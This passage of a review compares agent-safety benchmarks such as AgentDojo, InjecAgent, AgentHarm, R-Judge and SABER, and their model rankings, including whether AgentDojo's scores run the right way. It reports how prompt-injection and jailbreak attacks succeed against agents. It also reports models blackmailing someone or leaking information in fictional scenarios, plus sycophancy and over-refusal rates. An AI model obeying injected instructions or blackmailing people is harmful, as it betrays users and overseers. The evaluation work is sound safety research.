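| GPT-5.4 | 4% (1–13) | 100% (98–100) | 0% (0–7) | 24% (16–34) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% (1–13) | 50% (43–56) | 0% (0–7) | 36% (26–47) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% (2–16) | 100% (98–100) | 0% (0–7) | 12% (6–20) |
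| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% (2–16) | 100% (98–100) | 0% (0–7) | 45% (35–56) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% (2–16) | 55% (49–61) | 0% (0–7) | 33% (23–43) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% (4–21) | 50% (44–57) | 0% (0–7) | 39% (29–50) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% (6–24) | 89% (85–92) | 0% (0–7) | 35% (25–46) |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% (6–24) | 97% (94–99) | 0% (0–7) | 25% (17–35) |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% (8–29) | 76% (70–81) | 0% (0–7) | 36% (27–47) |
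| Kimi K2.5 | 20% (11–33) | 97% (94–98) | 0% (0–7) | 30% (21–41) |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% (60–84) | 40% (34–46) | 2% (0–10) | 67% (56–76) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% (88–94) | 42% (29–56) | 16% (10–26) |

Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because its hosting service limited the number of requests. Li and colleagues therefore left it out when they computed Kendall's W, but kept it in comparisons between pairs of benchmarks where it had both scores.

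Across the 11 models with complete data, Kendall's W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that four unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the rankings as no more alike than random orders, and consider this consistent with the four benchmarks measuring independent aspects of safety.

The study reports several models whose safety rankings reverse between benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the safest models on AgentHarm, yet every injection on AgentDojo appears to succeed against them. Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent but has one of the lowest violation rates on ODCV-Bench.

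They also computed τ_b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties, for each of the six pairs of benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, with a p-value of 0.016. It was not significant, because with six comparisons the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008.

### How much each benchmark can contribute to a ranking

InjecAgent hardly ranks these models. Ten of the 11 with complete data score zero, and Grok, the other, scores 2% because one attack in 50 succeeded. The confidence intervals for the models at zero extend to 7%, so the tie does not show that they are equally resistant.

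Li and colleagues expect benchmarks with different methods to rank models differently. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the two injection tests, have the same label on four of the six features, so they are the pair that ought to agree. Comparing their rankings could have tested the idea, but one of the two is almost entirely tied.

On AgentHarm, Grok earned full credit on 37 of the 50 tasks, while the other ten models each did so on 2 to 10. This clearly separates Grok from the rest, but the order of the other ten is very uncertain. If they all had the same true rate of about 10%, chance would still produce differences this large about one time in eleven.

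Differences in capability may also confound the AgentHarm scores, and the table omits the refusal rates and the results on harmless versions of the tasks that would help detect this.

GPT-5.4 graded its own AgentHarm runs as well as the other models' runs, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have biased its score. Even a small bias could change its rank, because with full credit on two more tasks, GPT-5.4 would fall from joint first place to fifth.

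ODCV-Bench avoids this problem because no model grades its own runs. It also separates the models better. Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 6% to 20%, is clearly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 35% to 56%, but many of the models in between have overlapping intervals.

The sample sizes for AgentDojo are uncertain. The table's note gives 250 cases per model, but Li and colleagues also mention that only five models completed Workspace Plus, so the other seven must have had fewer cases. According to the Inspect Evals documentation, Workspace Plus includes all the tasks in the ordinary office workspace. Office tasks therefore carried more weight in the averages of the five models that completed both.

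With InjecAgent nearly tied and AgentHarm separating mainly one model, most of the apparent disagreement comes from AgentDojo.

### Which direction the AgentDojo scores run

Li and colleagues label the AgentDojo column "targeted attack success rate" and compute it as 1 − security. This is correct if "security" is the share of cases in which the agent resisted the attack. If it is instead the share in which the attack succeeded, then 1 − security is the share of attacks that failed, and the column would be reversed, with the safest models at 100%.

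In AgentDojo, the original benchmark, each attacker goal has a "security function". Debenedetti and colleagues write that this function checks whether the attacker's goal is met, so a result of "true" means that the attack worked, although the name suggests the opposite. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, describes the security check the same way.

It is still unclear how the software that ran the test reported AgentDojo's result. Li and colleagues describe scripts and a log format that belong to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains a version of AgentDojo with the same five workspaces. That version might report the result unchanged or reverse it so that a higher number means a safer agent.

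The Inspect Evals documentation defines security in two opposite ways in the same line. It describes security as whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures how often the agent did carry it out.

Li and colleagues checked the AgentDojo results for consistency by comparing model rankings across workspaces. Among the four workspaces that most models completed, the correlations were high, from 0.76 to 0.92. They take this as confirmation that the scores of 100% reflect real vulnerability. But the correlations would be the same whether the scoring is correct in every workspace or reversed in every workspace, so they can't establish which end of the ranking is safe.

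#### Evidence from other tests

Other AgentDojo results make scores of 100% look implausible. The default attack in Inspect Evals is the "important instructions" message from 2024, which tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this attack succeeded in about 48% of cases against GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the ten models they tested. To score 100%, a model would have to obey every injection and complete every attacker goal, some of which require many steps.

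Published AgentDojo scores for close relatives of the twelve models are much lower:

- Ma and colleagues report an ASR of 6.9% for GPT-5.4-mini without a defence.
- *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. On the first attempt, ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2.2% of cases. Injections that tried to make the agent do the user's own task wrongly succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4%.
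- *aiAuthZ* (2026) had no successes in 20 banking cases against either of two models from 2026.
- *Kairos* (2026) reports an average of 47.0% for the older GPT-4.1, with 88.6% in the Slack environment and 21.4% in the travel environment.

If the column is reversed, the 100% printed for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro means an ASR of zero. That would be close to what these studies found for the newest models, and would match the three models' scores of zero on InjecAgent. Grok 4.20 would have an ASR of 60%, the highest of the twelve.

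The evidence is indirect, however, because none of these results is for any of the twelve models. A related model can behave differently, and developers may have trained the newest models on AgentDojo's attacks.

Two other results fit less well with the idea that the AgentDojo column is reversed. If it is, Llama 4 Maverick has an ASR of only 8% on AgentDojo, compared with 42% on InjecAgent. This is possible, since AgentDojo's tasks are harder for an agent and a less capable one may fail to carry out the attack, but it does not support the reversal. The other result comes from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a different test of injected instructions that includes three of the twelve models. In tasks such as preparing legal filings, attacks succeeded about 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 10% to 13% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 is therefore not generally immune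 to injection, though its ASR could still be zero against one old attack.

The column is more likely reversed than correct, but this is unconfirmed. The scorer's code would show which it is, as would a single recorded run in which the attack visibly succeeded or failed. Li and colleagues released summaries of their results for each model and benchmark but not the full logs, which take up about 700 megabytes.

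### How the result changes if the column is reversed

The values below were recalculated from the rounded scores in the table, not taken from Li and colleagues, and they show how much the results depend on the direction. They include the standard correction for ties, and the p-values are approximate.

| Models and benchmarks | W, AgentDojo as printed | W, AgentDojo reversed | Average W by chance |
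|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, four benchmarks | 0.19 (p = 0.67) | 0.56 (p = 0.01) | 0.25 |
| Without Grok: 10 models, three benchmarks | 0.22 (p = 0.75) | 0.48 (p = 0.17) | 0.33 |

The second row omits InjecAgent because all ten remaining models tie on it.

Neither row shows any sign of agreement when the column is read as printed. When it is reversed, the 11 models show moderate agreement that would rarely occur by chance. The conclusion that benchmark rankings are unrelated would then be wrong for these models.

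Much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would be the least safe model on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, W is still above the average expected by chance, but this much agreement would occur by chance about one time in six. So even with the column reversed, the results would be good evidence that the benchmarks agree about Grok, but not that they agree about the other ten models.

The recalculated 0.19 also differs from the published 0.10. Omitting the correction for ties gives 0.15, and rounding has too small an effect to explain the rest of the gap. Li and colleagues may have ranked tied models differently, which could make a large difference when ten of 11 models tie on one benchmark. The pairwise result for AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench is easier to reproduce, since the rounded table gives −0.54 and the published value is −0.53.

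Correlations between pairs of benchmarks show where the agreement would come from. These values are also recalculated from the rounded table:

| Pair | As printed | AgentDojo reversed | AgentDojo reversed, without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Reversing the column changes the sign of both correlations that involve AgentDojo. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench would then agree moderately even without Grok, so models that resist injected instructions would also tend to follow the rules when under pressure to meet a target. As printed, the table implies that models that obey more injections break fewer rules, which is a much stranger result.

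AgentHarm would still have almost no correlation with either benchmark if Grok were left out. Its ranking of the other ten models is so uncertain, though, that these low correlations are weak evidence of independence. They could reflect a real difference between the properties measured, or just noise.

Finding no correlation with InjecAgent would mean even less. InjecAgent's correlation with AgentHarm is 0.45, the second largest after the one between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and it depends entirely on the one attack that succeeded against Grok. A harder injection test, or a larger set of models like the one Wang and colleagues used in the other 2026 audit, could make the comparison more informative.

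The paper's most striking reversals would disappear along with the negative correlations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would do well on both AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and Grok would do badly on both.

Some differences between the benchmarks do not depend on the AgentDojo scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each earned full credit on 3 of the 50 AgentHarm tasks, but their misalignment rates on ODCV-Bench were 12% and 45%. Llama 4 Maverick followed injected instructions in 42% of the InjecAgent cases and Gemini in none, but Llama's misalignment rate on ODCV-Bench was 16%, against Gemini's 45%. A developer choosing between Gemini and Llama would therefore get opposite answers from InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench.

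## Up to 22 models on matched panels: a validity audit

Developers often choose a model using one agent-safety score in place of the others. Wang and colleagues published an audit of this shortcut in July 2026. They extended the twelve-model comparison by Li and colleagues with more models, a check of R-Judge's scoring formula, and several measurements from outside the safety benchmarks.

Before comparing any scores, the audit recorded what each benchmark measures. Because the benchmarks target different behaviour, their rankings were not expected to agree, and the audit stresses that disagreement does not make any benchmark invalid.

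### Design

Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks with their official code and scorers. The 22 models, from nine developers, date from 2024 and 2025, so all are well behind current systems.

| Benchmark | Test material | Score, higher is better | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 stored records | F1, specificity and balanced accuracy | 21 |
| InjecAgent | 300 injection cases | Share of readable outputs in which the attack failed | 22 |
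| AgentHarm | 44 harmful tasks | 1 minus the average credit earned | 19 |
| AgentDojo | 100 cases from the Slack environment | Security and utility | 5 |

Coverage differs partly because AgentHarm and AgentDojo require a model that can call tools directly. Qwen3-32B was excluded from R-Judge because 21% of its answers were unreadable. The main comparison of rankings uses only the 18 models that have results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

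Each model ran each benchmark once, so the audit cannot show how much the scores vary between runs.

The audit has AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to estimate a correlation with InjecAgent. It therefore lacks its planned check of convergent validity.

### A program that always answers "unsafe"

The result about R-Judge's headline metric, F1, is the firmest because it follows from arithmetic, not from a correlation. In the released version, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

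The table compares that program with four of the models. The table's percentages and most of its F1 scores are approximate because they were calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy.

| | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 100% | 96% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
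| o3-mini | 55% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39% | 21% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, much as the constant program does. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly half of the unsafe records. A developer who used Llama-3.1-8B as a monitor would have to ignore its alarms, while one who used o3-mini would miss many dangerous runs. Their F1 scores are practically equal despite this difference, but balanced accuracy clearly separates them.

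Wang and colleagues write that all five models below the constant program can tell safe records from unsafe ones. This is true of GPT-4.1-nano but overstated for Claude 3 Haiku, whose F1 works out to about 0.57. Its balanced accuracy was 0.51, which a model could easily get by guessing.

Whether R-Judge scores appear to be confounded by capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.16 for specificity. F1 and balanced accuracy both reward finding the unsafe records, which the more knowledgeable models tended to do better, while specificity depends only on the safe records.

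The low correlation between specificity and MMLU also depended on testing enough models. Among the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, it was 0.85.

### The same 18 models in three orders

These seven models illustrate how the rankings differ. The position among the 18 is in brackets, with 1 for the best score:

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1) | 0.32 (17) | 0.04 (18) |
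| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 (2) | 0.77 (11) | 0.40 (15) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4) | 0.87 (6) | 0.97 (1) |
| Nova Lite | 0.76 (5) | 0.88 (5) | 0.94 (2) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13) | 0.94 (1) | 0.79 (6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 (14) | 0.31 (18) | 0.28 (16) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 (16) | 0.89 (4) | 0.61 (11=) |

A developer who looked only at AgentHarm would pick Llama-3.1-8B, even though it obeyed about two thirds of the injected instructions when its output was readable. With only InjecAgent's results, the developer would instead pick GPT-4.1-nano, which earned more than half of the available credit on AgentHarm's harmful tasks.

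The choice of benchmark would matter much less for some models. Amazon's Nova Lite and o3-mini were among the best six on all three benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B was among the worst five on all three.

Llama-3.1-8B's first place on AgentHarm may be partly due to incompetence. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a crime as safe, and this small model often produced unreadable tool calls on InjecAgent. But incompetence does not explain the ranking as a whole. Across the 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, is only 0.12 (calculated from the published table). Some capable models, such as o3-mini, also scored high on AgentHarm.

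The three rankings have a Kendall's W of 0.37, again calculated from the published table. Three unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.33, and would reach 0.37 or higher about one time in three. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that agent-safety rankings need not agree, without relying on the uncertain AgentDojo scores that affect their result.

#### A trade-off that disappeared

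With 18 models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was 0.02. At an early stage, with seven models, it had been −0.64, which suggested that a developer has to choose between the two. A plausible explanation was that cautious models refuse to commit crimes but also flag harmless records as dangerous.

The early figure was not strong evidence, since one at least that large, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The other metrics do not show the trade-off either. On the 18 models, AgentHarm's correlation was −0.05 with R-Judge's recall, −0.09 with its balanced accuracy and −0.29 with its F1.

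The value of 0.02 is also imprecise. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to 0.39. The data show that the trade-off does not hold generally across these models, but a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

The correlations for the other two pairs are similarly uncertain. InjecAgent's correlation with R-Judge specificity was 0.30 across 21 models, and its correlation with AgentHarm was −0.33 across 19. The AgentHarm correlation stayed negative when Wang and colleagues excluded any one developer's models, but with so few models it could still be due to chance.

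### Adjusting for general knowledge

Two safety scores can rise together just because both are higher for more capable models. Partial correlation is a way to remove the influence of a third variable. If *r*<sub>xy</sub> is the correlation between two scores, and *r*<sub>xz</sub> and *r*<sub>yz</sub> are their correlations with the third variable, the standard formula is

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)).

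Suppose two scores correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.70 with general knowledge. Their partial correlation, controlling for knowledge, is (0.50 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02, so knowledge accounts for nearly all of the apparent relation.

Wang and colleagues used a version for ranks. They ranked the models by safety score, outcome of interest and general knowledge. They then used the knowledge ranking to predict the other two, and computed the rank correlation between the errors of the two predictions. A positive correlation means that models that do better on the safety benchmark than their knowledge predicts also tend to do better than predicted on the outcome.

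The audit measured general knowledge as the average of standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Neither test involves tools or planning, so a partial correlation can still reflect capabilities that the two tests do not measure.

### Three checks from outside the benchmarks

The audit compares the safety scores with three other measurements of the same models:

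- Task success is the share of 40 customer-service tasks that a model completed in the retail part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with a simulated customer.
- Misalignment safety is the share of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios in which the model did not blackmail anyone or leak information.
- Jailbreak safety comes from 50 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, a published test, each wrapped in three different jailbreak prompts.

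The first row below gives ordinary correlations with general knowledge. The other rows give partial correlations, adjusted for general knowledge. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
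| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

#### Task success

General knowledge predicted how well models did on legitimate tasks (p = 0.005). After accounting for general knowledge, no safety score had a detectable relation with success on those tasks. Such a relation would have suggested that the safety benchmark partly measures skill at using tools, which would count against its discriminant validity.

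The audit's failure to find a relation is weak evidence that none exists, because with so few models it had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. For AgentHarm, the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so models with safer scores could be much worse at ordinary tasks.

#### Blackmail and leaks

More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in the fictional scenarios, but the correlation of −0.44 is uncertain. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for o3-mini.

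Across the 20 models with both measurements, the correlation of knowledge with task success and its correlation with misalignment differ by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. This difference is better supported than the −0.44 correlation. Among these models, more knowledge went with higher task success but not with less misalignment.

Wang and colleagues later added 19 models, most of them newer, to the measurements of knowledge and misalignment. The correlation was 0.07 among the added models and −0.16 across all 40. They could not establish whether newer models differ, because the interval for the change includes zero.

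The positive correlation for R-Judge specificity is also fragile. On the 18 common models, the partial correlation with misalignment safety was 0.41 using specificity and −0.46 using recall, so a researcher could have concluded that models that judge well behave better or worse, depending on the metric. When Wang and colleagues extended the specificity comparison to 25 models, the correlation fell to 0.23. This was below the 0.30 minimum they had set for continuing, so they stopped running R-Judge on new models.

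#### AgentHarm and jailbreaks

The partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety is by far the largest in the table. Treating the models as independent gives a p-value of 0.0005, which remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the 19 models come from only eight developers, and models from one developer often share training methods. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, the 95% interval was 0.17 to 0.97. The relation is probably positive, but its strength is very uncertain.

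The agreement between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT is convergent evidence, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, that AgentHarm measures harmful compliance. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out crimes with tools, while StrongREJECT tests whether a chatbot will produce forbidden text, but both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Their agreement does not support reading AgentHarm as a measure of safety in general, and neither do AgentHarm's partial correlations with misalignment safety (0.13) and task success (−0.23).

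Wang and colleagues checked whether blanket refusal could explain their results, since a model that refuses everything would do well on both tests. They ran XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and found a correlation of −0.01 between AgentHarm safety and unnecessary refusals across 17 models. This makes blanket refusal an unlikely explanation, but the wider check they planned, which also covered R-Judge, had mixed results.

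A shared scoring method is harder to rule out as an explanation for the correlation, because both tests use OpenAI language models as judges. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks that do not involve agents. It found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their agreement better than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, replacing OpenAI's judge with Google's Gemini barely changed the jailbreak scores (ρ = 0.98), and replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the partial correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67. The result therefore does not depend on one company's judge, but the use of LLM judges in general could still explain part of it.

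In a larger comparison, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 chat models on each of eight safety benchmarks. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so tests of the same construct can agree closely. But a single common factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%.

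In one of the three factors, AdvBench, another refusal test, grouped with a medical benchmark rather than with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret this factor as sensitivity to harm in context. But AdvBench and the medical benchmark are also the only two of the eight that score answers by matching text, which could explain at least part of the grouping.

### Missing runs, unreadable outputs and changing plans

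The correlation of 0.72 leaves out Command R and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of AgentHarm scores the two models could have had, in steps of 0.01, and the partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to 0.90 and no longer exclude zero. The finding therefore applies to models that can complete AgentHarm's tool calls, and these may differ systematically from models that cannot.

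Unreadable outputs are a larger problem on InjecAgent. The share of readable outputs ranged from 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for o3-mini. Among the 18 common models, GPT-4.1-nano ranked first when unreadable outputs were excluded, but sixth when they were counted as successful attacks. Depending on how unreadable outputs were treated, the partial correlation with misalignment safety ranged from 0.26 to 0.40, and the partial correlation with task success ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. None of the audit's broad conclusions changed, but a developer comparing a few models could easily get a different winner.

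The same difficulty affects newer models. When Wang and colleagues tried R-Judge on GPT-5, only 20% of its answers were readable as verdicts, so they excluded it. GPT-5 can surely answer "safe" or "unsafe", which suggests that the testing software was at fault. The researchers also did not run InjecAgent, AgentHarm or AgentDojo on any of the added models, so the comparison of benchmark rankings is limited to models from 2024 and 2025.

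Wang and colleagues treat the whole analysis as exploratory. They wrote down hypotheses before each stage, but they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and nobody outside the group can confirm when they wrote the hypotheses. This matters little for the constant baseline, which anyone can recalculate, or for the reversals in the table of rankings. It matters more for the outside checks, where they chose among several outcomes, panels and metrics over time.

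### Thirteen models on nine benchmarks

No study has repeated the audit on current models, but Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report scores in *SABER* that allow part of the comparison. They ran 13 models on nine existing safety benchmarks before introducing their own benchmark for coding agents. The models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and most are newer than those in the audit.

Four of the nine benchmarks are especially relevant here. AgentHarm and InjecAgent appear in the audit too. AgentDyn tests injections in longer, changing tasks, and Skill-Inject hides instructions in the skill files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. These are the unsafe rates of seven of the models, so lower is safer:

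| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | AgentDyn | Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 27.7% | 8.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 59.5% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 4.0% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.9% | 7.5% | 87.2% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.4% | 6.5% | 85.0% | 69.7% |

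Rankings also reverse here, even between two tests of injected instructions. Kimi-K2.5 looks much safer than MiniMax-M2.5 on AgentDyn but much less safe on Skill-Inject. Ling-flash-2.0 shows the same pattern, but its low rate on AgentDyn may reflect incompetence, since it failed or refused without good reason on about a quarter of SABER's own tasks.

Hu and colleagues did not measure how well the rankings agree overall. Kendall's W for these four benchmarks, calculated from all 13 models, is 0.64, compared with an average of 0.25 for unrelated rankings (p ≈ 0.002). The rankings agree much more strongly than in either 2026 audit.

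The agreement comes from the two ends of the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did well on nearly every benchmark, and the three DeepSeek models did badly on most of them. Without those five, W drops to 0.17. Removing the best and worst models usually lowers agreement, and eight models is a very small sample, so the drop does not prove that the benchmarks disagree about the rest. But it does mean the agreement does not help a developer choose among models in the middle.

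The injection tests InjecAgent and AgentDyn tend to agree, with a correlation of 0.63, which partly makes up for the missing comparison with AgentDojo. AgentDyn and Skill-Inject, however, have a correlation of only 0.21, while the highest of the six correlations, 0.83, is between Skill-Inject and AgentHarm, where the attacker is the user. How closely these benchmarks agree therefore does not depend only on what they set out to measure. One possible reason is that some developers invest more in every kind of safety training.

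AgentHarm and InjecAgent are the only pair of benchmarks that Hu et al. and Wang et al. both tested on a reasonable number of models. The correlation between them is 0.50 across one panel of 13 models and −0.33 across a second panel of 19 older models. Neither is statistically significant, and the two studies used different numbers of test cases and scored AgentHarm differently. Still, a researcher who saw only the first panel might conclude that the benchmarks measure something in common, while one who saw only the second might suspect a trade-off.

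Every AgentDyn injection failed against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is another reason to doubt their AgentDojo scores in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The printed table implies that every AgentDojo injection succeeded against these two models, which would be surprising given the AgentDyn result.

Benchmarks can rank models in the same order but disagree about how safe they are. Claude Opus 4.6 had or shared the lowest unsafe rate on all four benchmarks, and it also came first on SABER's own tasks. Yet it took a harmful action in 54.7% of the SABER runs that Hu and colleagues counted, which exclude runs where a model failed or refused without good reason.

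## The same benchmark under different test conditions

On AgentDojo's original leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o has an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.7%. In Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of benchmarks, the same snapshot has an ASR of only 31.4% under the same attack. The Inspect documentation for the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues gives both results, along with a pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

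| | Original leaderboard | Inspect version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASR | 47.7% | 31.4% ± 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ASR | 7.3% | 8.5% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, utility without attack | 69.1% | 68.8% ± 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, utility without attack | 88.7% | 83.3% ± 3.8 |

The documentation lists three differences between the Inspect version and the original. The Inspect version includes only version 1.2.1 of each task, omits the example defences, and uses Inspect's own software to run the agent and its tool calls. The missing defences should not matter here, because these scores are for undefended models.

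The task version probably matters because it changes the mix of cases. The leaderboard's 47.7% is 300 successes in the original 629 cases. The Inspect version has 14 attacker goals in the office workspace instead of six. This raises the total to 944 cases and the office's share from 38% to 59%. An ASR of 31.4% on 944 cases is about 296 successes, almost the same as before, so the new cases could explain the whole drop if they hardly ever succeeded against GPT-4o. But successes against Claude rose from 46 to about 80, so the new cases may not be that hard, and the change in software may also have contributed. Running the original 629 cases in Inspect would separate the effect of the software from that of the new cases.

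Claude is safer than GPT-4o in both versions, though the gap shrinks from 40 points to 23. A developer whose model had an ASR of 40% in Inspect would wrongly conclude that it was safer than GPT-4o if they compared that score with the leaderboard. A third version, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, is the US AI Safety Institute's modified copy of the original code, so the name "AgentDojo" could refer to any of the three.

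### Multiple choice and open answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest study of test conditions, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without a scaffold. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. The benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), repetition of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreement with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones (XSTest with OR-Bench).

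Gringras collected 62,808 answers and scored 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the requests were for Gemini 3 Pro.

In a side experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
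| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% with multiple choice, but Opus led by 75% to 60% with open answers. With only 70 sycophancy questions, each gap has a wide margin of error, but the lead shifted by 30 points between formats.

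The experiment does not isolate the effect of format, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open ones. A generally lenient judge would have raised all five scores, but the last two did not rise. The judge could still have been lenient on particular tests, since it used different grading instructions for each.

The estimate for BBQ has also changed. Gringras's first account, the February 2026 post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a difference of 16.2 points. The score for open answers is the same in both accounts, but the multiple-choice score is 83.0% in the first and 94.3% in the later one.

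### Scaffolds

The main experiment compared a direct question with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of answers to direct questions were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Much of the drop under map-reduce seems to come from the format. When the model split a multiple-choice question, the parts almost never included the answer options, which reappeared only in the last step. Gringras restored the options to every part for 200 questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop for four models but none for Llama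 4.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the shares of answers on the sycophancy test that were not sycophantic:

| Model | Direct question | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Opus drops from first place to third, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.5. The five-model average barely changes, from 33.8% to 34.2%, because Llama's gain offsets Opus's loss.

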